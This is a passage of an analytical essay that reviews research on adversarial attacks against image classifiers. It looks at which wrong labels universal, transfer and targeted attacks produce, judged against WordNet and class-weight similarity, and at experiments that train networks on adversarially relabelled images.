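Universal perturbations reach distant labels differently, by sending many categories to the same label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each category to the label that most of its photographs received after the attack. The graph split into separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to a single "dominant" label. Mopuri and colleagues found that the labels after the attack came from only 17 percent of the 1,000 categories.

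(They say that this covers all 50,000 validation photographs, which can hardly include the ones whose labels did not change. At a fooling rate of 78.9 percent, about 10,500 photographs keep their labels. With about 50 photographs per category, those alone would need some 210 categories, or 21 percent. The figure probably describes the changed labels only.)

It is not clear why these labels dominate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so a push in almost any direction is likely to end up in one. *FG-UAP* (2022) found that its universal patterns also sent most photographs to a few labels, and that the most common was the label the network gave to the pattern on its own. A universal pattern therefore seems to contain enough evidence for one class to override whatever is in the photograph. By contrast, GoogLeNet called the panda's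 noise "nematode" but the altered panda "gibbon".

If that is right, a universal perturbation's wrong label tells us about the pattern and the network but very little about the photograph. Its QI-Wup score would then be high because most pairs of categories are far apart in WordNet. If the perturbation changes the labels of a tiger and a teapot to "wool", that does not show that the network detects wool-like features in either of them.

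### Dogs that stay dogs

Mopuri and colleagues also took 800 photographs of dogs from 117 breeds and counted how often the attacks on GoogLeNet changed the label from one breed to another. They describe the share of such changes as "significantly high" for attacks tailored to each photograph. Universal perturbations also changed some labels to other breeds, even though they tend to produce a few dominant labels.

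This is consistent with the large errors of meaning caused by FGSM and PGD, because the same attack can make mostly small errors on dogs and large ones elsewhere. ImageNet has about 499,500 pairs of categories, and 5 percent of them, roughly 25,000, score above the threshold of 0.7 and so count as close. The 120 dog breeds form 7,140 pairs with each other, so more than a quarter of the close pairs in ImageNet are pairs of dogs. Nearly every likely wrong label for a beagle is another dog, whereas the likely wrong labels for a mixing bowl are scattered around WordNet.

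Mopuri and colleagues go further in their conclusion, saying that strong attacks such as PGD achieve fooling rates above 85 percent by confusing similar, fine-grained categories. Confusion between dog breeds cannot account for most of that, because dogs are only about 12 percent of the categories. Supporting the claim would require similar counts for birds, snakes, vehicles and other groups, which they did not publish. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* reports a much larger count, in which many untargeted wrong labels were plausible, at least for attacks that transfer from one network to another.

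Whether an error counts as large also depends on the comparison, since networks make some distant mistakes without any attack. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) used iNaturalist-H, a collection with 1,010 categories of living things in an eight-level family tree based on genetics, to measure mistakes made with and without an attack. They scored each mistake by the height of the nearest ancestor shared by the true class and the wrong label.

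One of the six networks in the comparison labelled 31.4 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and its mistakes had an average height of 3.21. After 50 steps of PGD, it labelled 12.3 percent correctly, and the average height was 3.20. For the other five, the average heights before and after the attack differed by at most 0.05. The attack caused many more mistakes but barely changed their average height. All six networks had gone through adversarial training, though, and networks without it may behave differently.

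Jeanneret and colleagues then limited which rival classes PGD used. Leaving out only the most distant classes lowered accuracy even further than ordinary PGD did, but tighter limits, which kept only closer relatives of the true class, did not. An attack on whole branches of the tree produced the largest mistakes but succeeded least often. So the most distant labels seem harder to reach, but these results do not show that the closest ones are the easiest.

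### Coral, yurts and eggnog

Mopuri and colleagues took the similarities between categories from the network's last layer, because WordNet does not record whether two categories look alike and they thought it would be very difficult to collect people's judgements for so many categories.

That layer receives a list of internal responses h, and calculates each class's logit as W_c · h + b_c, where W_c is a list of weights for class c and b_c is a constant. The logit is high when the responses line up with the weights, so one can think of W_c as a template for the class. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their templates:

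Vis(i, j) = (W_i · W_j) / (‖W_i‖ ‖W_j‖)

In GoogLeNet, these similarities range from about −0.25 to 1, and 95 percent are below 0.1. QI-Vis, the third measure, counts a changed label as a large visual error if its similarity to the original label is below 0.1.

The most useful examples are pairs of labels that are close by one measure but not the other. Under DeepFool, GoogLeNet confused brain coral, a rounded coral covered in winding ridges, with jackfruit, a large fruit with a bumpy skin. Their Wu-Palmer score is 0.46, well below the threshold for closeness in meaning, though higher than for most ImageNet pairs (about half score below 0.4). Their template similarity is 0.23, more than double the threshold. A second pair scored 0.35 for meaning and 0.17 for templates. In both cases the wrong label had ranked second before the attack.

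These mistakes reflect surface pattern rather than meaning. Mopuri and colleagues point out that the network learns the categories only from photographs, without being given the information that coral is an animal and jackfruit is a fruit. They also say that such cases are not very common, and that the top-ranked labels are usually close in both appearance and meaning.

Similarity can also come from what surrounds an object. GoogLeNet labelled a yurt, a round tent, as an alp. The similarity of the templates is 0.137, just above the threshold. Mopuri and colleagues think the label is partly due to the background of sky and open country, which is also common in pictures of mountains. But they add that a yurt's outline resembles a mountain's, and we can't separate the two explanations from this example. To do so, one could paste the same yurt into a car park and the same landscape behind another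 object, then repeat the attack on both images.

The background is easier to explain in the eggnog example. The network labelled a photograph of eggnog as "mixing bowl", and the templates have a similarity of 0.25. Almost all the eggnog photographs have a setting much like that of a mixing bowl, because the drink has to be in a container. In another example, DeepFool made the reverse change, from "mixing bowl" to "eggnog".

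It is debatable whether "mixing bowl" is a wrong label for a picture of eggnog in a bowl, because the attack may only have changed which of two visible things the network labels. Other attacks moved the mixing bowl's label much further, to labels such as "wool" and "viaduct".

### What the class weights measure

QI-Vis measures similarity for the network, so the word "visual" overstates what it captures. Because the similarities come from the weights of the same network that the attacks fool, some of the results are hard to avoid.

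Consider an idealised photograph whose internal responses line up exactly with the template of its true class. Assume also that all the templates have the same length and that the constants b_c are equal. If c is the similarity between the true class's template and a rival's, the distance to the rival's boundary in the space of internal responses is

distance = ‖h‖ · √((1 − c) / 2)

For a rival with c = 0, this distance is 0.71 times the length of h. For c = 0.23, the value for brain coral and jackfruit, it is 0.62. The nearest boundary always belongs to the rival with the most similar template. Real photographs are more complicated, and DeepFool measures distance in pixels, but an attack that seeks the nearest boundary should still usually choose a class with a similar template. DeepFool's low visual confusion is therefore weak evidence that its mistakes look reasonable to people.

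The templates contain information about a network's behaviour. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared them with the mistakes that eight network designs made on unaltered photographs from two collections of 100 categories. The match was better in networks whose templates paired classes that are closely related in WordNet. Where a network paired distantly related classes, they suggest that the cause may be a shared environment, fine visual detail or inconsistent labelling. A high cosine alone doesn't show whether two classes look alike, as a coral and a fruit can, or tend to appear in the same setting, as tents and mountains do.

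Mopuri and colleagues defend the measure by saying that their four networks closely agree on the similarities. The average variance across the networks was 0.0006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.02. This is less impressive because nearly all the similarities are close to zero. The networks had also learned from the same photographs. If photographs of yurts usually include sky, all four networks could learn to associate the two and therefore agree.

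Another problem is that Mopuri and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.1 from GoogLeNet's similarities and applied it to all four networks. ResNet-152 then had the fewest large errors of meaning and the most large visual errors. Its mistakes may follow meaning more than appearance, or its templates may be generally less similar to each other than GoogLeNet's, which would make the threshold stricter for ResNet-152. A separate threshold for each network, placed so that 95 percent of its pairs fall below it, would have ruled out the second explanation.

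None of this shows whether a person would find the pairs alike. *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (2021) measures the similarity of ImageNet classes in three ways, using a network's confusions, people's judgements and WordNet. It distinguishes the first two because people consider more than appearance when they compare objects.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses judgements from people who chose the odd one out among several pictures, and finds that the final layers of networks match these best. It contrasts this with earlier studies of perceptual similarity, meaning how alike two pictures look, in which the middle layers of small networks matched best. The last layer, which supplies the templates for QI-Vis, may thus be closer to people's general sense of which things belong together than to their sense of which things look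 the same. According to the paper, Roads and Love collected human similarity judgements for ImageNet in 2021. These could now be used to score the wrong labels against human opinion, which Mopuri and colleagues had considered impractical.

### Choosing targets by similarity

Another way to study similarity is to choose the wrong label in advance and see how hard it is to reach. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) gave every category a fixed "most similar" and "least similar" target. The least-likely-class attack also chooses a label in advance, but its choice depends on the network and the photograph, including any background objects.

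They did this four times. One pair of targets came from Wu-Palmer scores in WordNet, and the other three pairs came from trained models that turn a category's name into a list of numbers. The cosine between two lists measures how similar the names are. Two of these models, BERT and TinyLLAMA, were trained on text alone, and the third, CLIP, was trained on pictures with their captions. They attacked three networks, EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2.

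Besides FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, the study used two more attacks. MIM takes many gradient steps like PGD but carries some momentum from one step to the next. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, so it does not need the weights. Averaged over all five attacks and three networks, the most similar target was easier to reach whichever method had chosen it:

| Source of the targets | Most similar target reached | Least similar target reached |
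|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% |
| TinyLLAMA | 45.9% | 39.9% |

The difference is 12 percentage points for WordNet and 16 for CLIP, but these averages combine attacks that behave very differently. Averaging the published figures for each attack over the three networks gives a clearer picture:

| Attack | WordNet, most similar | WordNet, least similar | CLIP, most similar | CLIP, least similar |
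|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19% | 3% | 19% | under 1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 33% | 13% | 34% | 4% |
| SPSA | 28% | 5% | 26% | under 1% |
| MIM | 98% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| PGD | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Similarity between the original label and the wrong one matters a great deal for the weaker attacks but hardly at all for PGD, which can produce almost any label on the list given enough steps. A targeted PGD attack that changes a tiger's label to teapot therefore does not show that the network ordinarily confuses the two. The success rate of a weak attack and the size of the smallest successful change are more informative.

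FGSM usually changed the label, but not to its target. When it aimed for CLIP's least similar targets, between 88 and 94 percent of the photographs changed label, depending on the network, but at most 1 percent received the intended one. An attack on the toy tiger also missed its target, producing "jaguar" instead of "hyena". Carlini-Wagner, by contrast, usually either reached its target or left the label unchanged.

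The results do not separate meaning from appearance. Categories that are close in WordNet usually look alike, and CLIP was trained on pictures, so its similarity scores for two names may partly reflect how the things look. BERT and TinyLLAMA were trained only on text, and their "most similar" targets were harder to reach than CLIP's, which would fit an effect of appearance. However, WordNet contains no pictures either, and its targets were the easiest of all to reach. A better test would use pairs that look alike but are unrelated in meaning, such as brain coral and jackfruit. If a weak attack changed the label from brain coral to jackfruit more easily than to another sea animal that looks nothing like brain coral, appearance would be the better explanation.

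Filus and Cruz-Duarte also measured how far the final label was from the true class according to the attacked network's own templates. They ranked the classes by similarity and scaled the ranks from 0 for an unchanged label to 1 for the most remote class. For the least similar targets, the highest average for any network and attack was 0.49 when they chose targets with WordNet and 0.57 when they used CLIP. A label picked at random would average about 0.5. For these networks, then, the labels most remote in WordNet are no further from the true class than random ones. This may be partly because many distant pairs have the same WordNet score. The networks' templates seem to reflect which classes are close in meaning much better than which are furthest apart.

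## 289,244 adversarial examples sorted by wrong label

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* examines the wrong labels that seven networks gave to 289,244 adversarial examples. It extends the count from dogs to dozens of other WordNet groups, counting how often an image's wrong label belongs to the same group as its correct label.

### A random aim and a second network

Five of the seven networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) pass small filters over the image. The other two, ViT-Base and ViT-Large, are vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other. The researchers kept only the 19,025 validation photographs that all seven networks labelled correctly, 38 percent of the total. They altered each photograph with an attack on one network, showed the result to the other six, and counted one example each time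 one of the six changed its label. With 42 ordered pairs of networks and two attacks, each photograph could produce at most 84 examples, and the average was about 15.

The attacks were PGD, with 50 steps and a budget of 38/255, and Carlini-Wagner. PGD supplied 173,549 of the examples and Carlini-Wagner 115,695.

The study calls the resulting errors untargeted, but its formula for PGD lowers the loss for a "selected class", as a targeted attack does. In an earlier paper from largely the same group, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues drew that class at random from the wrong classes. If the attack failed, they drew another, up to five times. After every step they checked whether any of the other six networks had changed its label, and they saved the examples with the smallest change to the image. The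 attack therefore had a target, but any wrong label from another network counted as a success.

Choosing the target class at random makes the results easier to interpret. An ordinary untargeted attack gives the runner-up class extra weight in the gradient, which could by itself keep the wrong label close to the true one. Here the gradient pushed towards a random class, which for a tiger would be another feline about 12 times in 999. If the second network had just predicted the attack's target class, its wrong labels would have been spread roughly evenly across the list.

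The wrong labels look nothing like a uniform draw from the 999 wrong classes. The second network had already ranked 71.1 percent of them among its five best guesses for the clean photograph, and 59.6 percent among its three best. Because the correct label always ranked first, the top five included only four wrong classes and the top three only two. A uniform draw would pick one of those classes 0.4 and 0.2 percent of the time, respectively.

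(The paper's text puts the number of top-five labels at 215,717 and calls this approximately 71 percent, but it would be 74.6 percent of 289,244. The supplement gives 71.5 percent for PGD and 70.5 percent for Carlini-Wagner, which average out to 71.1, so the mistake is probably in the count.)

### Dogs, birds, cats and hoofed mammals

The table shows how often the wrong label was in the photograph's own WordNet group, and how often it would be if it were picked uniformly at random from the other 999 classes.

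| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Uniform draw | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 7 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% | 30 |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% | 33 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% | 28 |

Canines have the highest rate and the lowest ratio. The ratio is a bit unfair for canines, since it could not exceed 8 even if every canine image kept a canine label. Still, the feline figure is at least as good evidence as the canine one that wrong labels follow some kind of similarity, because the list has only 12 other felines.

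A similar pattern appears when the attacker knows the network's weights, which suggests that the second network isn't responsible for it. In *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) ran an untargeted attack, FGSM repeated in small steps, directly on ResNet-50, using three photographs from each of the 1,000 classes. They sorted the labels into 11 broad WordNet groups. The attack changed practically every label, but 59.5 percent of the new labels stayed in the old label's group, compared with about 10 percent for a uniform draw. Of 390 dog photographs, 336 (86 percent) were labeled as another kind of dog, close to the 84.6 percent in the larger count.

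(These 3,000 photographs included some that ResNet-50 had mislabelled from the start. In 8.2 percent of cases the "attack" ended on the correct label, so the share of real errors that stayed in their group may be slightly lower than 59.5 percent.)

### The cats that left

The feline group has 13 classes. Eight are ImageNet's wild cats, including the tiger, and the other five are presumably domestic cats. If a network labels a tiger "jaguar", "snow leopard" or "tiger cat", the label is still in the feline group. "Hyena" is outside it because WordNet classifies hyenas as canines, so a hyena labeled "poodle" is still in the canine group.

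Of the 3,895 examples made from feline photographs, 1,897, or 48.7 percent, received a label that was not a feline. The supplement does not list these labels, but its figures for wider groups give a rough idea of how many were other mammals. Of the examples made from all mammal photographs, 12,653 received non-mammal labels. At most 8,205 of those came from canine photographs, because only that many canine examples received a non-canine label. Between 12 and 35 percent of the examples made from other mammals therefore received non-mammal labels. If felines are typical of these mammals, between a quarter and three quarters of the 1,897 feline examples were labeled as non-mammals. This range is too wide to show whether they more often received a mammal label like "hyena" or a non-mammal label like "teapot".

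For photographs of felines, 75.9 percent of the wrong labels were among the second network's top five predictions for the clean photograph, but only 51.3 percent were other felines. So at least 24.6 percent of the wrong labels were non-feline labels already in the network's top five, which is about half of all the non-feline labels. Many of these may name something else in the photograph or something that often appears in the same surroundings, as "alp" may have done for the yurt.

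The rate also varies a lot between networks. The supplement breaks it down by network, apparently by the one that the example fooled:

| Network | Felines that stayed felines | Top-five rate, all organisms |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 45.3% | 86.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 44.4% | 75.4% |
| VGG-16 | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2% | 70.8% |
| ViT-Base | 51.1% | 55.6% |
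| ViT-Large | 53.6% | 62.0% |

AlexNet and SqueezeNet supplied more than half of the feline examples. Without them, 58.5 percent of felines stayed felines, so the finding that nearly half left the category partly reflects two old or very small networks. Better networks don't always make closer mistakes, though. The two transformers were the hardest to fool, but their wrong labels were the least likely to come from their own top five predictions. Perhaps only fairly large changes could fool them, and a large change can move an image past the classes nearest to it, as happened with the toy tiger. The published figures do not test this explanation.

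The feline percentages are not very precise. The 3,895 examples come from only 319 photographs, and examples made from the same photograph probably tend to get similar labels. If they always got the same label, the margin of error on the 51.3 percent would be 5 to 6 points, instead of 1.6 points for 3,895 independent examples.

### Objects leave their groups more often

Images in large groups are more likely to get a wrong label from their own group simply because the group is large, so the fairest way to compare animals with objects is to pair groups of about the same size.

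| Animals | Classes | Stayed | Objects | Classes | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% |
| Arachnids | 9 | 52.3% | Stringed instruments | 8 | 30.9% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | Protective coverings | 27 | 12.7% |
| Arthropods | 47 | 67.1% | Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | Devices | 125 | 33.7% |

In every pair, the object group's wrong labels stayed within the group less often, though wheeled vehicles came close to arthropods. The 12 classes that WordNet groups as "mechanism" had the lowest rate. Other mechanisms made up 1.6 percent of their wrong labels, barely more than the 1.1 percent that picking labels uniformly at random would give.

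The wrong label was already among the second network's five best guesses in 72.8 percent of cases for organisms and 70.2 percent for artefacts. Even for mechanisms, the rate was 63.8 percent. Attacks therefore don't seem to cause much wilder errors on objects than on organisms, though the two groups differ in how well the network's top guesses match WordNet.

A likely reason is that WordNet arranges animals roughly by descent, and related animals tend to look alike, whereas it arranges artefacts largely by what they are for. Two mechanisms can serve similar purposes and have no visible feature in common. If wrong labels followed the meaning of a category, mechanisms would have been labelled as other mechanisms much more often than they were. This seems to me the best evidence in the study against the idea that wrong labels follow meaning as such. It doesn't establish that they follow the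 look of the object, because things found together on a workbench or in a kitchen also end up close together in a network's ranking.

### Photographs that were easy to tip over

The 289,244 examples are about 18 percent of all the combinations of photograph, attack and pair of networks. They come disproportionately from photographs for which another label was already close to the correct one in probability. Ozbulak and colleagues sorted the photographs by the ratio of the second-highest probability to the highest, then measured how often PGD examples made on ViT-Large fooled AlexNet. The rate was 1.7 percent in the tenth of the photographs with the smallest ratio, where the correct label had the clearest lead, and 88.2 percent in the tenth with the largest. Dogs are over-represented, perhaps for the same reason. A canine photograph supplied 21 examples on average and a feline photograph 12.

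Saving the smallest change has a similar effect, because it records the first label to overtake the correct one and not any that might have come later. For the toy tiger, the recorded label would be the jaguar, not the hyena. An attack that used its whole budget every time would probably give a top-five rate below 71.1 percent.

This may also explain why the choice of attack mattered little. In the comparison by Mopuri and colleagues, PGD pushed the original label far down the ranking, while Carlini-Wagner barely moved it. Here, 85.7 percent of canines and 53.8 percent of felines stayed in their groups under PGD, compared with 83.2 and 47.5 percent under Carlini-Wagner. Most of the difference between the attacks disappears when both stop at the first changed label, which supports the suspicion that the difference came from the size of the changes to the images.

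Ozbulak and colleagues also ran a version of PGD with momentum, which fooled the second network in 67 percent of combinations and produced 535,775 further examples. Including these would have made the sample less selective, but *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* left them out of its count.

The budget of 38/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 15 percent of the brightness range, almost four times the limit in the comparison of seven attacks. Noise of that strength is probably visible on plain surfaces. Ozbulak and colleagues chose this budget as a compromise, because an earlier study of transfer had allowed up to 30 percent but they found budgets of 45/255 and above excessive. Many examples stayed well below the limit. Those that PGD made on ViT-Large and that fooled AlexNet had an average maximum change of about 20/255.

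The limit was large enough that changing a label did not always require an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues also tried random noise and an even brightening or darkening of the whole image, within the same limit. For 9,615 of the 19,025 photographs, at least one of the seven networks changed its label. Those labels would make a much better baseline than a uniform draw, but neither paper sorts them into groups. If random noise changed "tiger" to "jaguar" as often as PGD did, the new label would show only which class the network ranks next for that photograph, not anything specific to adversarial noise.

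### Whether a plausible mistake is a success

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* asks whether an adversarial example should count as a success if its wrong label is very similar to the right one. It contrasts mistaking one brown dog breed for another with misreading a road sign and causing an accident. The concern is reasonable, because an attack's success rate on ImageNet depends partly on how many dogs are in the test, and a person might make many of the same errors.

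Every network in the study had named the right breed before the attack, so the attacker caused the error. Closeness in WordNet is a poor guide to harm. More than half of the wrong labels for snakes were other snakes, but ImageNet includes both garter snakes, which are harmless to people, and rattlesnakes. How serious a confusion is depends on what someone uses the label for.

One response is to build attacks that can't succeed with a plausible label. Shamsabadi and colleagues had already done this in 2020, using their 11 groups. Their attack minimises

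Σ max(0, zᵢ) − max zⱼ, with i running over the labels in the original label's group and j over all the others

so it pushes down every positive logit in the group and pulls up the strongest logit outside it. A second term makes the change resemble an ordinary photo filter, such as sharpening, instead of noise within a fixed pixel budget.

The groups lead to some odd rules about which attacks succeed. The "dogs" group has 130 labels, which matches the number of canines in WordNet, so it presumably includes the hyena. The tiger is one of 88 labels in "other mammals". An attack on a tiger would then fail if the label became "zebra", which is in the same group, but succeed if it became "hyena".

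Against ResNet-50 itself, the sharpening version moved almost every label out of its group. The same images changed 40.7 percent of the smaller ResNet-18's labels, but moved only 22.1 percent of all its labels out of their group. So 46 percent of the images that fooled ResNet-18 received a label from the group that the attack was designed to avoid. This agrees with the larger count, in which the second network's wrong label rarely looked like a random target.

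The target of an attack on one model carries over to another model to some extent. When Shamsabadi and colleagues used small steps to push images toward ResNet-50's least likely class, ResNet-18 gave about 65 percent of the images that fooled it a label outside their original group, compared with 41 percent for the untargeted version of the same attack.

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, change the test instead of the attack. A pixel budget treats all changes of the same size alike. They measure how far a change moves a photograph towards real photographs of other classes. Take a training photograph from another class, at distance D and in direction u. A change δ then has the score

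threat(δ) = max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½ · D)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the length of the part of δ that points along u. They calculate this for 50 training photographs from each class and keep the highest score. A score of 1 means that the change has gone halfway to one of those photographs. A network has to keep its label only for changes that score below a chosen limit.

A second version uses WordNet to account for how closely classes are related. It multiplies D by a number W between 0 and 1, which is small for closely related classes. If W were 0.2 for tiger and jaguar, a change to a tiger photograph would reach a score of 1 a tenth of the way to a jaguar photograph, instead of halfway. Changes towards jaguars would quickly exceed the limit and drop out of the test, while changes towards teapots would mostly remain. The test therefore doesn't penalize a network for being less stable between similar classes.

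This makes allowances for certain changes to the picture, not for wrong labels. Noise that makes a network label a picture "jaguar" doesn't have to change the picture in the direction of any photograph of a jaguar, and if it doesn't, the weighting for jaguars hardly affects it.

The weighting made almost no difference. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six networks built to resist attacks, using pixel changes of up to 16/255. The best, ConvNeXt-L, kept the correct label for 25 percent of photographs under the pixel limit alone. That rose to 32 percent when the changes also had to satisfy the unweighted score, and to 31 percent with the weighted one. The weighted and unweighted results differed by no more than a percentage point for any of the six. The researchers call this surprising and take it to mean that the networks fail to separate even distant classes.

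The test may be part of the reason. The weighted version allows fewer changes, so an exact test could never give a lower result with weighting than without it, yet ConvNeXt-L's weighted result was lower. Muthukumar and colleagues used standard attacks and trimmed them afterwards to fit the score, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for the score would often be more accurate. They also recorded only whether each label changed, not which wrong label replaced it. Sorting the wrong labels by WordNet group, as the 2021 count did, would test their explanation more directly. If these networks can't separate distant classes, far fewer of the mislabeled dog images should be labeled as other kinds of dog.

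## Networks trained only on the wrong labels

Counts of wrong labels show which classes a network assigns to attacked photographs, but not whether the noise contains anything that belongs to those classes. Noise that makes a network label a tiger "hyena" may contain a faint pattern that also occurs in photographs of hyenas, or it may work because of an accident of that network's weights. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this by training new networks on attacked images with the wrong labels, then checking whether these networks could classify ordinary photographs correctly.

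### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. They use two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, to keep the formulas short.

A feature is useful if its value tends to have the same sign as the label. With E for the average over all images, the condition is

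E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

A feature is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on ordinary images, but under attack the correlation becomes negative, so the feature counts as evidence for the wrong class.

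A simple case shows which features are at risk. Suppose a feature measures how far an image lies along one direction in the space of pixel values, and ordinary photographs spread along that direction with a standard deviation of σ. Scaling the variance to 1 means dividing by σ, so a change of length ε can move the feature by up to ε/σ, and the average agreement under attack is

ρ − ε/σ

With ρ and ε both at 0.5, this is 0.4 if σ is 5 and −2 if σ is 0.2. The non-robust features here are directions in which photographs vary little, but the variation still depends on the class. The small variation may also be why people don't notice these features. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points. For a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

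Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, because using any feature that predicts the label lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

### Relabelling a whole training set

The experiment starts with a ResNet-50 trained in the normal way on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph x, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class t and searched for a nearby image that the network would label t:

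x_adv = argmin L(x′, t), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

They used 100 steps of PGD. Each step follows the gradient itself, whereas the version described earlier uses only its signs. They also limited the length of the whole change, to 0.5 for CIFAR-10, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about 2.3/255 each.

They then replaced the altered image's true label with t and repeated the process for the rest of the training set. To a person, the new training set looks like the original photographs with nearly all the labels wrong. Finally, they trained a new network on only these images and labels and tested it on clean, correctly labelled photographs.

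They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, they drew t from all ten classes with equal probability, including the true one. About a tenth of the images therefore kept their correct label, but this doesn't help the new network, because a picture of a cat is equally likely to have any of the ten labels and so nothing visible in it predicts its label.

In the other version, a fixed rule changes every label to the next class in the list. In CIFAR-10's usual order, all the cats are labelled "deer" and all the dogs "frog". This is a harder test because the visible content now predicts the training label perfectly. A network that learned to recognise cats and answer "deer" would fit the training set but get almost every clean test photograph wrong, which is worse than guessing. To do well on those photographs, it has to rely on the noise instead of the visible content.

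Ilyas and colleagues repeated both versions on restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's categories into nine groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. The table gives the share of clean test photographs that each network labelled correctly.

| Training images and labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
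| Altered photographs, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed-rule version, the training set contained no cats labelled "cat", yet the network labelled 43.7 percent of the clean CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing. It gave only 16.2 percent of the photographs the label the rule had assigned to their class.

Ilyas and colleagues tried several training settings and had no correctly labelled validation images for choosing among them, so they could have picked the settings that gave the best test results. To check for this, they also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a more recent set of photographs in the same ten categories. Networks trained on the random version scored 55 percent, and those trained on the fixed-rule version scored 44 percent.

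The restricted ImageNet scores are less impressive than they look, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 categories in the nine groups. If the test photographs have the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58 percent. Even if it got every dog right, a network would need to classify 71 percent of the other animals correctly to score 87.9 percent, but only 15 percent to score 64.4 percent. Neither relabelled training set encouraged the networks to default to "dog", since the random version makes all nine labels equally common and the fixed rule gives "dog" to a much smaller group. Even so, the CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret.

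### Explanations other than hidden patterns

Noise that pushes a cat towards "deer" might contain very faint traces of features a person would recognise in a deer. They would be too weak to see in any one picture, but a network could combine them across thousands. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that these traces explain a small part of the accuracy in the random version. In the fixed-rule version, the visible content of the photographs counteracts any such traces.

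Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control using noise from an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change that network's label, so the noise should contain few patterns that predict the target. New networks trained on these images classified 25.2 percent of clean photographs correctly in the random version and 5.8 percent in the fixed-rule version. The fixed-rule network gave 65.5 percent of the photographs their shifted label, so it had mostly learned, for example, to recognise cats and label them deer. The contrast with 16.2 percent is strong evidence that the original result depends on the noise. But 25.2 percent is well above chance, which suggests that the noise carries some visible or nearly visible information about the target.

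The definition leaves a gap, which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, citing another comment by Goh, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019). A feature could count as useful and non-robust by combining a robust, useful part, such as stripes, with a fragile pattern unrelated to the class. An attack would then only have to alter the fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a network trained on such noise would learn that pattern and do no better than guessing on clean photographs.

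Perhaps the noise just copies the first network's weights into the new one. In a very simple classifier, this is exactly what happens. Suppose that a classifier for two classes multiplies each of its N training images by its label, +1 or −1, and uses the sum w as its weights. Noise aimed at label t moves an image by ε in the direction of t · w/‖w‖. A new classifier trained in the same way on the altered images and their targets then has the weights

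w′ = Σ tᵢxᵢ + N · ε · w/‖w‖

With random targets, the photographs are added with random signs and mostly cancel, while the noise always adds up in the direction of w. For 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10's size and a noise budget of 0.5, the noise adds up to a vector of length 25,000, while the photographs' sum is typically no longer than about 12,400. If a fixed rule reverses every label, the photographs no longer cancel and add up in the direction of −w. The new classifier then works only if the noise outweighs the photographs, which makes the fixed rule the harder test.

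*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* proves a similar result for a network with one hidden layer, assuming that the training images are at right angles to each other. Even noise confined to a few pixels contains enough information about the classes for the network to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the assumption about the images and instead assumes that the network is very wide.

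I think the result is still informative even if the second network is copying the first. The first network learned from photographs, and the test uses photographs that neither network had seen. If the noise exploited only accidental quirks of the first network, copying those quirks would not help the second network recognise a real deer.

### A tiger pushed towards "hyena"

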